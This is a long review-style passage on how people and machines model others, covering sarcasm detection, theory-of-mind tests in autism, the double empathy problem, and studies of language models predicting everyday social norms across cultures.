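Most collections of sarcastic text don't distinguish between intended sarcasm, which the author meant, and perceived sarcasm, which a reader hears. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) separates the two. In *iSarcasm* (2019), people labelled their own tweets, then other people labelled the same tweets. The second group scored 0.616, where 1 would mean finding every sarcastic tweet without picking any sincere ones, so they missed or wrongly suspected a good deal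 of sarcasm.

This matters for machines too, because a model trained on outsiders' labels learns what sounds sarcastic to outsiders. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) compared models trained on authors' labels with models trained on outsiders' labels. The models trained on outsiders' labels were better at predicting the kind of label they had been trained on. Outsiders and models have only the text to go on, while the author also knows what she was thinking.

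Some test sentences come with too little context to tell whether the speaker is being sarcastic. The sarcastic items in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) include "I love your shoes. Great shoes." with no information about the situation or speaker. Most people who say this probably like the shoes, so a reader who calls it sincere isn't showing poor understanding of people, even if the answer is marked wrong.

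### A shortage of context or a limit on modelling

Much of the difficulty in these experiments comes from missing context. People's scores fell from about three quarters correct to little better than chance when they couldn't hear the speaker's voice, and the eight models' scores fell from 69% to 30% without the discussion around a comment. A written story makes sarcasm easier to recognise because it mentions the storm and leaves out most of what doesn't matter. In conversation, the listener has to work out that the storm matters, but he can also see the speaker's face and may know that she always complains about the weather. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that models often do worse than people because they can't see or hear what their users can and usually don't remember earlier conversations.

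Missing context can't explain all the errors. People did better than the models on the Chinese comments when given the same text, and some autistic children misunderstood stories that other children understood. But the people had spent years on Chinese social media and knew jokes and catchphrases that the text didn't explain. Some autistic children and some models did very well on at least one test, so there was no sign of a fixed barrier to understanding sarcasm.

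Some remarks are ambiguous on purpose. A colleague who writes "Thank you for the advice, it's exactly what I needed" may be hinting at her annoyance in a way she can deny. The best a model could do is treat both readings as possible, but a test with one correct answer would mark that wrong.

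## Tests of mind-reading in autism, and misunderstanding in both directions

Anyone who treats autistic people's social difficulties as evidence about the limits of modelling people assumes that non-autistic people have a good model of others and that autistic people lack one. Psychologists have tested autistic people's understanding of others for forty years, but have only recently begun to test how well non-autistic people understand autistic people.

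### Sally's marble

The best-known test comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. A child who says "in the basket" has used Sally's belief, which the child knows is false, to predict what she will do.

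The experimenter also asked which doll was which, where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning. Every child answered these questions correctly, so a wrong answer about Sally didn't come from mixing up the dolls or forgetting the story.

| Group | Children | Predicted that Sally would look in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 20% |
| With Down's syndrome | 14 | 86% |
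| Other children, mostly aged four | 27 | 85% |

The autistic children were nearly twelve on average and had higher verbal ability than the children with Down's syndrome. The 16 who failed all pointed to the marble's real location. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group don't use a theory of mind, which would make other people's behaviour very hard to predict.

A 1992 experiment by Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss made this conclusion more convincing. They had children take an instant photograph of a scene, then moved an object and asked where it would be in the photograph. Autistic children did well, although the photograph was out of date much as Sally's belief was, so their difficulty seemed to concern beliefs in particular. Rebecca Saxe cites this experiment in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, a commentary in The Transmitter, and asks why the many different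 biological causes of autism should all have the same effect on theory of mind. But four of the 20 autistic children in the 1985 study had passed, so it was never clear that all the causes had this effect.

### Passing when asked

In later studies, many more autistic people passed, especially those who were older and more verbally able. In 1994, Francesca Happé suggested that they might be "hacking out" a strategy for solving the test instead of understanding beliefs as other people do. That would explain why someone could pass the test and still find conversation difficult.

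In 2009, Atsushi Senju and colleagues tested a version of this idea by recording where people looked without asking them anything. They showed films to 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis within autism, and 17 non-autistic adults. In the first films, a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes. Two windows lit up, a chime sounded, and a woman reached through the window above the box with the ball. Viewers soon learned to look at that window before she moved.

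In the last film, the puppet moved the ball while the woman was looking away, then took it out of the scene. The woman would still expect to find the ball where she had last seen it. Because the ball was gone, its real location couldn't draw the viewers' eyes to either window.

All the adults with Asperger syndrome had passed the standard spoken tests. Yet they looked equally long at each window, while the non-autistic adults looked longer at the one the woman would be expected to open. Thirteen of the 17 non-autistic adults looked at that window first, compared with eight of the 19 with Asperger syndrome, but this difference could be due to chance. Senju and colleagues (2010) reported a similar result in autistic children. According to The Transmitter's *Social spontaneity*, Senju's review of more than three dozen studies concludes that many autistic people can interpret social information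 when asked but don't do it unprompted.

Later studies have cast doubt on the looking test. The researchers had adapted it from a 2007 experiment with two-year-olds. In 2021, Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original experimenters, repeated that experiment with 160 toddlers in two laboratories. Only about half of the toddlers looked at the correct window, even when the woman knew where the ball was. Louisa Kulke and colleagues had reported in 2018 that several tests of this kind replicated only partly or not at all, including with adults. If the test doesn't reliably make non-autistic people look ahead, its results are weak evidence that autistic people fail to.

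In a 2015 study, Tobias Schuwerk and colleagues found a difference between autistic and non-autistic adults, but it disappeared when participants watched the scene again after seeing how it ended. One example may have been enough for the autistic adults to start anticipating the ending. Senju's account may still be right about everyday life, where people are rarely prompted to consider what someone else thinks. Even if it is, autistic people would have a model of other people and differ from non-autistic people in how readily they use it.

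### What the tests measure

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, argue that the whole line of research is unsound. They report that several well-known findings have failed to replicate, and that scores on the tests often don't correlate with each other or with how people get on socially. If two tests give unrelated scores, at least one of them is not measuring theory of mind.

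LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, sets out three conditions that a lack of theory of mind would have to meet to explain autism. Nearly all autistic people would have to share it, but the proportion who failed false-belief tests was 85% in one study, 45% in another and 10% in a third. It would have to be specific to autistic people, but deaf children, blind children and children with language impairments also often fail the tests. It would also have to appear before the behaviour it explains, but signs of autism may be visible at 18 to 24 months, and non-autistic children don't usually pass the tests until they are about four.

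Language could account for much of this. A question such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" puts one sentence inside another, and LaCroix cites studies in which children's vocabulary predicted their scores better than whether they were autistic did. But language is a less convincing explanation for the 1985 experiment, in which children with Down's syndrome passed despite weaker language than the autistic children.

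LaCroix also questions the answer counted as correct. The 1985 researchers often call the second doll "naughty Anne" in their writing, and a child who thinks of her that way might expect Sally to guess that the marble has moved. He admits that this may sound contrived. The idea also leaves open why so few of the other children thought of it.

His main argument is that defenders of the theory face a dilemma. If the tests do measure theory of mind, then the many autistic people who pass have one, and the claim that autistic people lack it is false. If passing doesn't count, because autistic people may have worked out a strategy for passing without one, then it is hard to see what result could count against the claim, and he calls it pseudoscience. He adds that defenders give non-autistic children who fail a benefit of the doubt that they don't give autistic children who fail for the same reasons.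 Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in 2000 that non-autistic three-year-olds might fail because the task is demanding in other ways, and that they "surely" have a theory of mind.

The defenders have a better answer than LaCroix allows. From the claim that "they pass by another route", Senju's team predicted that people who pass when asked would not anticipate what others will do unprompted, and then tested this. The claim is more than an empty excuse because that prediction could have failed, and given the trouble with the test, it may still fail. Defenders can also fall back on the weaker claim that autistic people do worse on average. In 2016, Michael Lombardo and colleagues, including Baron-Cohen, analysed how hundreds of autistic and non-autistic adults did on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Between 45% and 62% of the autistic adults belonged to groups that had great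 difficulty, and the rest did about as well as non-autistic people.

An average difference of this kind is much weaker than the original claim, and it may not even be about theory of mind. In *Judging meaning* (2020), autistic and non-autistic adults took tests that included awkward dialogues, grammar and drawing inferences from stories. People who scored well on one test tended to score well on the others, and most of the differences between the groups were fairly subtle. Zwickel, White and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the building blocks of social cognition*, likewise describe the social difficulties of autistic people as "far from global". Many autistic people plainly model others well enough to pass these tests, so their difficulties in conversation can't be explained simply by an inability to model others.

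### Animations without an agreed meaning

In another common test, participants watch animations of triangles and other shapes, which Uta Frith and Happé published in 2000. Some are meant to suggest one character coaxing or surprising another, and others to show aimless movement. Autistic people have tended to agree with the researchers' labels less often than non-autistic people have.

Non-autistic people disagree with the labels too. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of 'social' animations don't always square with researchers' labels* describes how Rekha Varrier and Emily Finn analysed the responses of 1,049 non-autistic adults to ten of these animations. Nearly everyone agreed that triangles moving in straight lines like billiard balls were not social. But when a fish-like oblong appeared with a circle trailing something like a fishing line, some viewers saw a social interaction,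 some didn't and some weren't sure. Activity in brain areas that respond to social scenes also tended to match what the viewer saw rather than what the researchers had intended.

Happé welcomed the study because it confirmed on a large scale that people read rich mental states into triangles. That is a fair reading, and the test has some value, since some animations did produce near agreement. But triangles have no thoughts, so researchers can check an answer only against the animator's intention and what most people see. An autistic viewer who sees only a circle and an oblong may therefore be giving an unusual answer, but not a wrong one.

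### Non-autistic people misread autistic people

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that researchers had studied only one side of a two-sided problem. When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each has failed to grasp what the other meant, but usually only the autistic person gets a diagnosis. Milton called this the double empathy problem. *The social self* (2026) quotes a later formulation, which describes it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)" and says it is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

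A problem shared by two groups can look like it belongs to one of them when that group is much smaller. Suppose a class of 30 has one autistic pupil, and that conversations between this pupil and the others are equally awkward for both sides. The autistic pupil has awkward conversations with all 29 classmates, while each of them has awkward conversations with only one. A teacher watching the class would conclude that one child has a social problem, and would probably send that child on a social skills course.

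Several experiments show that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people. In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke or being kept waiting. Non-autistic viewers then watched the films and guessed which event each person was reacting to. They were less accurate when the person was autistic. Blank faces didn't explain the difference, since other viewers rated the two groups as equally expressive for three of the four events.

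Rosanna Edey and colleagues also used moving triangles that year, but had autistic and non-autistic people make the animations. Non-autistic viewers were better at recognising the mental states in animations made by non-autistic people than in those made by autistic people. Autistic viewers had no comparable advantage with animations made by other autistic people, so the experiment supports only part of Milton's idea.

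Differences in movement may be part of the explanation. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, cite evidence that autistic and non-autistic people move differently, and that each group predicts the actions of its own members more accurately. They also cite studies in which non-autistic people overestimated how self-centred autistic people were, or said they had helped an autistic partner when their behaviour showed no sign of it. People may misunderstand someone else without realising it, as did the students who emailed each other sarcastic remarks.

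Autistic people also tend to make less favourable first impressions on non-autistic people. In 2017, Noah Sasson and colleagues had non-autistic people judge autistic and non-autistic adults from a few seconds of video or audio, or from a photograph. The judges were less willing to talk to the autistic adults or sit near them. The difference disappeared when judges read only a transcript of what each person had said. *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone* (2026) links such judgements to exclusion and bullying.

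A judge who dislikes a stranger or finds him awkward may still guess correctly what he is thinking. But people who avoid somebody after ten seconds won't find out much more about him, so a bad first impression can leave them with an inaccurate model of him. The transcripts also suggest that lessons in what to say may do little to improve first impressions, because the autistic adults' words were not what put the judges off.

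### A story about a bear

If misunderstanding comes from a mismatch, two autistic people should understand each other well. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested this in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), using a version of the children's game in which a message passes along a line. A researcher told the first person in each chain a surreal story about a bear, with 30 details to remember. That person told it to the next, and so on through eight people, each alone with one partner at a time. Three chains had only autistic people, three had only non-autistic people, and three alternated between the two. The 72 participants knew which kind of chain they were in.

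People in the mixed chains passed on fewer details. Crompton and colleagues describe this as a steeper decline, but their own regression doesn't match that description. Others have often repeated the claim that information was lost faster when autistic and non-autistic people talked to each other.

| Chains | Average details passed on | First person (estimate) | Eighth person (estimate) | Details lost per person |
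|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 12.4 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Autistic | 13.0 | 20.2 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixed | 8.9 | 14.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The mixed chains started more than five details behind the others and then lost slightly fewer details per person. Crompton and colleagues also recalculated each score as a percentage of what the first person had passed on. The mixed chains still did worse, averaging 52% against 59% in the non-autistic chains and 64% in the autistic ones, but again the rate of loss along the chain did not differ significantly.

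The gap at the start is curious, because the first person in both mixed and non-autistic chains was non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher. The difference was that in mixed chains, they retold it to an autistic person. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first speakers may have been nervous about talking to an autistic person, or may have simplified the story to be helpful. If so, the listener lost information because of what the speaker assumed about autistic people. But there were only three such speakers. If one or two of them had poor memories, everyone after them in the chain had less to pass on, and the statistics didn't account for this because they treated the 72 people's scores as independent.

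### The larger study

In 2025, the team published a much larger version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The journal had accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so they couldn't choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results. The chains now had up to six people, and half of the mixed ones began with an autistic person. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual text. About a third of the participants were not told who in their chain was autistic.

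The loss of information in mixed chains did not replicate. Mixed chains passed on about as much information as the other two kinds and lost it no faster. There was also evidence that the type of chain made no difference. The data were about eight times as likely under a model that ignored the type of chain for the fictional story, and 125 times as likely for the factual text.

Autistic people again passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did, with one exception the researchers hadn't predicted. Chains of autistic people lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than chains of non-autistic people. The effect was small, only just significant and absent for the factual text, so it may be due to chance.

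Participants also rated their rapport with their partners by scoring how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward the conversation had been. In the 2020 study, rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains and clearly lower in the mixed ones. Autistic chains had moderately better rapport than mixed chains when listeners rated the person who told them the story, but not when speakers rated their listeners. In the larger study, autistic chains did not have this advantage over mixed chains.

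| Rapport in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 500 | Autistic chains | Mixed chains |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers, compared with non-autistic chains | 33 points lower | 36 points lower |
| Listeners, compared with non-autistic chains | 21 points lower (not significant) | 22 points lower |

Non-autistic people therefore got on best with each other, while autistic people had about the same rapport in autistic chains as people had in mixed ones. Yet Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that autistic people preferred learning from autistic people, and the article's own discussion makes a similar claim. A gap of one or two points out of 500 is weak evidence for this. The university's press release, which appeared as Neuroscience News' *Autistic and Non-Autistic People Communicate Equally Effectively*, says the findings "confirm"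 those of the smaller study, but the abstract printed below it describes a contrast between the two.

Knowing who was autistic improved rapport slightly, by about 20 points for listeners. The effect for speakers was similar but not quite statistically significant.

*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic adults* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with a puzzle. Each person showed the next how to twist a chain of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog. Again, the mixed chains did no worse. This is useful evidence about a different task, but it doesn't count as a fresh sample, because the 310 participants came from the same three universities over the same period and seem to have been mostly the same people.

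Crompton and colleagues think the new participants may have differed from each other in so many ways, such as age and ethnicity, that whether they were autistic mattered less. They also suggest that younger autistic people may mask more, which could have smoothed their conversations with non-autistic partners. Both explanations are possible but untested. Retelling a story is also an easy kind of conversation. One person knows what to say, the other knows to listen, and neither has to work out whether "How are you?" is a real question. Most of the misunderstandings that autistic people describe happen in less structured conversations.

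### A dispute about the concept

Lucy Livingston and Punit Shah, who had earlier studied compensation, criticise the idea of double empathy in an article with Luca Hargitai, *The double empathy problem* (2024). They argue that it is too vague to yield definite predictions, and that researchers confuse it with several other concepts. The experiments above illustrate this. People cite them all as evidence about double empathy, but guessing what happened to someone in a film, wanting to sit next to someone and remembering someone's story about a bear are different things, so a person could do well at one and badly at another. The critics advise against applying the idea in clinics until the research is stronger.

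Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that this is a double standard. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the view that autistic people lack empathy has no clearer foundation. They add that questionnaires often treat non-autistic behaviour, such as eye contact, as a sign of empathy, and so may measure how autistic someone is. They also count autistic people's own accounts as evidence, and think a concept like empathy may never be fully measurable.

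The charge of a double standard seems justified, but it weakens the rival view without strengthening the double empathy problem. Bollen and van Grunsven's answer to the disappointing results with autistic pairs is more worrying. They argue that autistic people grow up among non-autistic people and learn their norms, so they may mask even with each other, and trouble between two autistic people doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis. *All the workplace is a stage* (2026) explains such trouble in much the same way, and this explanation could well be true. But if good conversations between autistic people support the hypothesis and bad ones don't count against it, it is open to the objection that LaCroix made to the theory of mind account. Its defenders could answer this by predicting, for example, that pairs of autistic people who mask less will understand each other better.

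Research on Milton's idea has found fairly good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people, and mixed evidence that autistic people read each other especially well. That is enough to undermine the assumption that non-autistic people have a good model of people in general, because their model works best on people like themselves.

### If accuracy depends on similarity

If people do understand each other better the more alike they are, it makes little sense to ask whether someone has an accurate model of people without saying which people. Anna may read her non-autistic friends very well and her autistic cousin badly. Her cousin's trouble reading Anna would then reflect how different the two of them are more than any limit on what a mind can model.

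Similarity would matter most where people rely on their own reactions to interpret others. For example, *Communication in Autistic Adults* (2025) reports that non-autistic pairs have better rapport when they look at each other more and say "mm" more often, while autistic pairs have better rapport when they do both less. A non-autistic speaker who gets few signs of interest from an autistic listener may think she is bored, because his own silence would mean that. He could correct the mistake if somebody told him, or if he noticed over a few conversations that she remembered everything he had said.

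So being unlike someone makes them harder to understand, but people can reduce that difficulty with information and practice. Autistic people who camouflage have often learned in great detail how non-autistic people react, even though they would react differently themselves. Watanabe and Kuruma, in *Understanding Empathy Toward Dissimilar Others in Challenging Everyday Interactions*, found that people without disabilities could empathise considerably, though perhaps not fully, with disabled people facing everyday difficulties. The difficulty of understanding someone unlike oneself may also be small when people can put things into words, which could explain why the mixed chains did as well as the others in the 2025 study.

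A modeller unlike any human would have this handicap with everyone. Heal's argument implies that it would have to learn from evidence how Anna thinks. Autistic people have shown that such learning is possible, at least for someone who has much in common with the people they are learning about, including a human body, a language and many ordinary needs. It is unknown how well a modeller without those things could learn this way, and no experiment on autistic and non-autistic people could answer that question, because the two groups are too alike.

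Such a modeller might also pick up the majority's blind spots. If most of its examples came from non-autistic people, it would learn to interpret silence as they do. Its overall score would barely reflect the problem. If it interpreted 80% of non-autistic people's remarks correctly but only 50% of autistic people's, and 2% of the people in the test were autistic, it would average 79.4%. Testing it on more autistic people would help only if they supplied the right answers themselves, since non-autistic judges might make the same mistakes as the modeller and mark its wrong answers correct.

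## Tests of machines that learn social norms from text

People can write social norms down for a machine, or the machine can learn them from text that people wrote for other purposes. Engineers tried the first approach first, and ran into many of the same problems as people who write social skills manuals.

### Norms written for machines

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff entered millions of statements by hand in a formal language and sorted them into contexts, so that Cyc could store both that vampires don't exist and that Dracula is a vampire. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes how Cyc processed a story about a man called Fred shaving in the morning. Cyc contained the fact that people have no electrical parts, but nobody had thought to add that holding a razor doesn't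 change what someone is. Cyc therefore counted Fred's electric razor as part of him and generated a question about whether he was still a person while he was shaving.

Later collections used ordinary English and many more authors. For Social Chemistry 101 (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues had online workers write about 292,000 rules of thumb for everyday situations, many taken from advice columns and internet forums. For example, the rule that people should report crimes applies to someone who wants to call the police on the neighbours, but it is too short to help that person decide what to do when a neighbour's birthday party runs ten minutes late.

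NormBank (2023), by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, is a collection of 155,000 norms. Each one labels a behaviour as expected, acceptable or taboo under particular conditions, such as the setting and people's roles and ages. This deals with some exceptions, but there are so many possible combinations of conditions that any collection has to leave out nearly all of them.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a language model, online in 2021. Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million human judgements, many of them from Social Chemistry 101, so that it could also judge cases outside the collection, without looking up rules. It answered that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was fine, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. But users soon got it to approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". It had probably learned that such phrases usually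 make an action more acceptable, and like Wittgenstein's pupil, it continued the pattern in a way its developers didn't intend.

For a while, general language models were not much better. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 had only a basic understanding of norms and needed extra help to match elementary school pupils. Later models did far better without being given a special list of norms.

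### Predicting the average American

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings.

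The models had to estimate the average rating that people in the United States would give. Each model did this five times per scenario, and the researchers used the mean of its answers. They then compared each model's average error with how far each participant's own ratings were from the group's averages.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounding to whole numbers |
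|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios (R² = 0.89). GPT-5 did slightly better on this measure, at 0.91, although its average error was larger. The two measures can give different results because a model that rated every scenario one point too high would still put them in the right order.

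The scenarios extend a 1974 study by Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard, and the models' training data could include its published ratings. But memorizing those ratings can't explain most of the result, because fewer than half of the 555 scenarios come from that study and norms may have changed in the fifty years since.

### Why the comparison favours the machine

The participants gave their own opinions, while the models estimated the average opinion. The blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), which praises the study, explains that performing well means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgement. A participant who says dogs don't belong in bars therefore gets a poor score, even if she knows that most people don't mind them.

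The size of this handicap can be estimated from the published figures. The averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, based on about 40 ratings each. The standard deviation of individual ratings was therefore about

0.32 × √40 ≈ 2 points.

If ratings follow a bell curve, people are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean:

0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points.

A typical participant would therefore be about 1.6 points from the average even if they understood the norm perfectly. A participant who knew the norm and was trying to predict the average might have matched or beaten GPT-4.5's error of 0.68, so the gap between 0.68 and 1.6 doesn't show that the model is superhuman. Even a perfect predictor would have had an error of about 0.26, because 40 people are too few to give an exact average.

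Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are mainly reporting a shared norm, and only partly a personal preference. This argument has some merit, since participants were asked how appropriate a behaviour is, not whether they like it. But if they were reporting only a shared norm, the spread of two points would consist of mistakes about it, and Americans seem unlikely to be wrong so often about their own manners. The researchers accept that a future study should give people and models the same task.

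In another study, people and chatbots took the same test of social judgement. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* reports that some of the chatbots did better than people on average, though Google's Gemini sometimes rated an action as the best choice in one run and the worst in another. The advantage in the American study may therefore not come entirely from the unequal tasks. An error of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 9 is also small regardless of how well the participants did.

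### Mistakes the models share

Some of the models' errors were large, and several models often made the same ones.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

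Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of people reading hymns and prayers in church, while three of the models treated reading as a private activity that ignores the service. Mumbling usually sounds bad, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk. Films and novels may also make kissing in a cinema seem more acceptable than it is to other people in the audience. These explanations are plausible but untested. The disagreement about reading in church may come more from the wording than from a gap in what the models had learned about church, and a model given the phrase "following the hymns in a hymn book" might have got it right.

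The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini). A small part of this correlation comes from chance variation in the human averages. If the 40 people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, every model would seem too lenient. But with a standard error of 0.32, this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the correlation must come from the models.

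Asking several models for a second opinion is less useful than it seems when their errors overlap. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) measured how often 18 language models were right and wrong on the same questions, using a statistic that equals 1 for complete overlap. It averaged 0.86 among the models and 0.39 among people, so approval of a plan by two friends is better evidence than approval by two models. Combining the models' answers raised their score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

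### Other societies and other decades

Strimling and colleagues warned that models might do worse outside the United States. Researchers from the same team could test this with data from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Appropriateness varied more between situations than between cultures, according to *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (Mälardalen University, Sweden, 2025). For example, people all over the world disapprove of listening to music on headphones at a funeral but accept it in the street. A model could therefore do fairly well in most countries without any information specific to them.

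For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings across scenarios in one society | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Correlation across societies for one scenario | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
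| Differences between societies, compared with their measured size | 49% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| People in a society whom the model beat, on average | 55% | 46% | 82% | 58% |

The models correctly predicted that arguing is more acceptable in some settings than in others, but they were poor at predicting which countries are stricter about it. Their advantage over individuals also shrank, even though people still gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average. GPT-5 had beaten 99% of the Americans in the earlier study, but it beat only 55% of people in the average society and 5% in one society.

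Making countries look too similar is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who knows little about Mongolia does best to guess that it is close to the world average. With correlations this low, the models would probably have made smaller errors if they had estimated even smaller differences. Their main problem was that they couldn't predict which way most societies differed.

The models did better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. A travel guide may warn visitors not to kiss in public, but is less likely to mention where people object to someone reading a newspaper.

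Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models could tell how norms in Algeria differ from those in Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. On average, 70% of survey respondents were students. This probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of all respondents, and telling GPT-5 to predict students' ratings hardly improved its score.

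The models did even worse at estimating change over time. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the societies. When the models estimated ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, they got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time, and only Gemini did better. Part of the measured change may come from differences between the two surveys, but the result fits Collins's concern about machines outside society, because a model that can't identify which norms changed in the past will have difficulty detecting when its own information is out of date.

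### Knowing a norm and knowing what to do

In all these tests, a model only had to rate a short description. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real situation by using 1,077 short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action from five, and then the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping at once would be cooperative, but both hikers may get stuck unless the helper first moves to dry ground.

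People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the video, the model scored 22.1%, so the wording of the answers revealed little about which was correct. Rezaei and colleagues examined how GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about 100 of the tasks, and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor judgement about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The two models' most common mistake was misjudging which actions were sensible in the situation. They less often gave priority to the wrong norm.

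Rezaei and colleagues made the test hard by choosing scenes in which norms conflict and removing questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. The models saw only one frame per second. They all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models may score much higher. Giving a model similar examples to consult improved its results by about 10% on scenes it hadn't seen. The model could evidently use these examples without anyone turning them into rules.

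Other tests with pictures and video have produced conflicting results. Dolan (2025), in *AI vision*, reports that GPT-4V's ratings of social scenes closely matched people's in one study. Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues* reports that the models in the Johns Hopkins study struggled to predict how people had rated three-second clips.

An agent among people also has to predict what happens after someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that most of the closed models it tested rated the wrongness of behaviour much as people do, but that models predicted more punishment and confrontation than people did. The models also recommended confrontation more often when asked what observers should do, while people still preferred restraint. If a man pushes into a queue, for example, most people would probably agree that this is rude but say nothing.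 A robot that could recognise the rudeness but did not account for this restraint might confront him.

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which judges had five minutes to chat with a person and a program at the same time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet slang, and 36% of the time when it had only minimal instructions. GPT-4.5 could follow the norms of casual chat well enough to fool strangers, but it needed to be told what kind of person to play. The test was also an easy setting, because the program only had to type for five minutes and didn't have to read faces or maintain a friendship.

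### Answering when asked

The gap between GPT-4.5's two results illustrates a more general difficulty. A question such as "How appropriate is it to read in church?" already specifies the relevant behaviour and situation. In everyday life, people have to notice for themselves that a norm applies.

Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on "prompted" theory of mind, in which a machine thinks about someone's mental state in response to a cue. People also do this spontaneously, without intending to. Someone in a shop queue may see cake and champagne in the next basket and guess that the buyer is celebrating. An AI shopping assistant that missed this might spoil the buyer's mood with a budget reminder. But staying silent could also be a mistake if the purchase would overdraw the account,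 so the assistant has to work out which concern matters more.

Gurney and colleagues make an argument but report no new experiment. They rely partly on eye-tracking studies of autistic people and infants, which have replicated poorly. But the distinction doesn't depend on those studies, and researchers can test it in machines.

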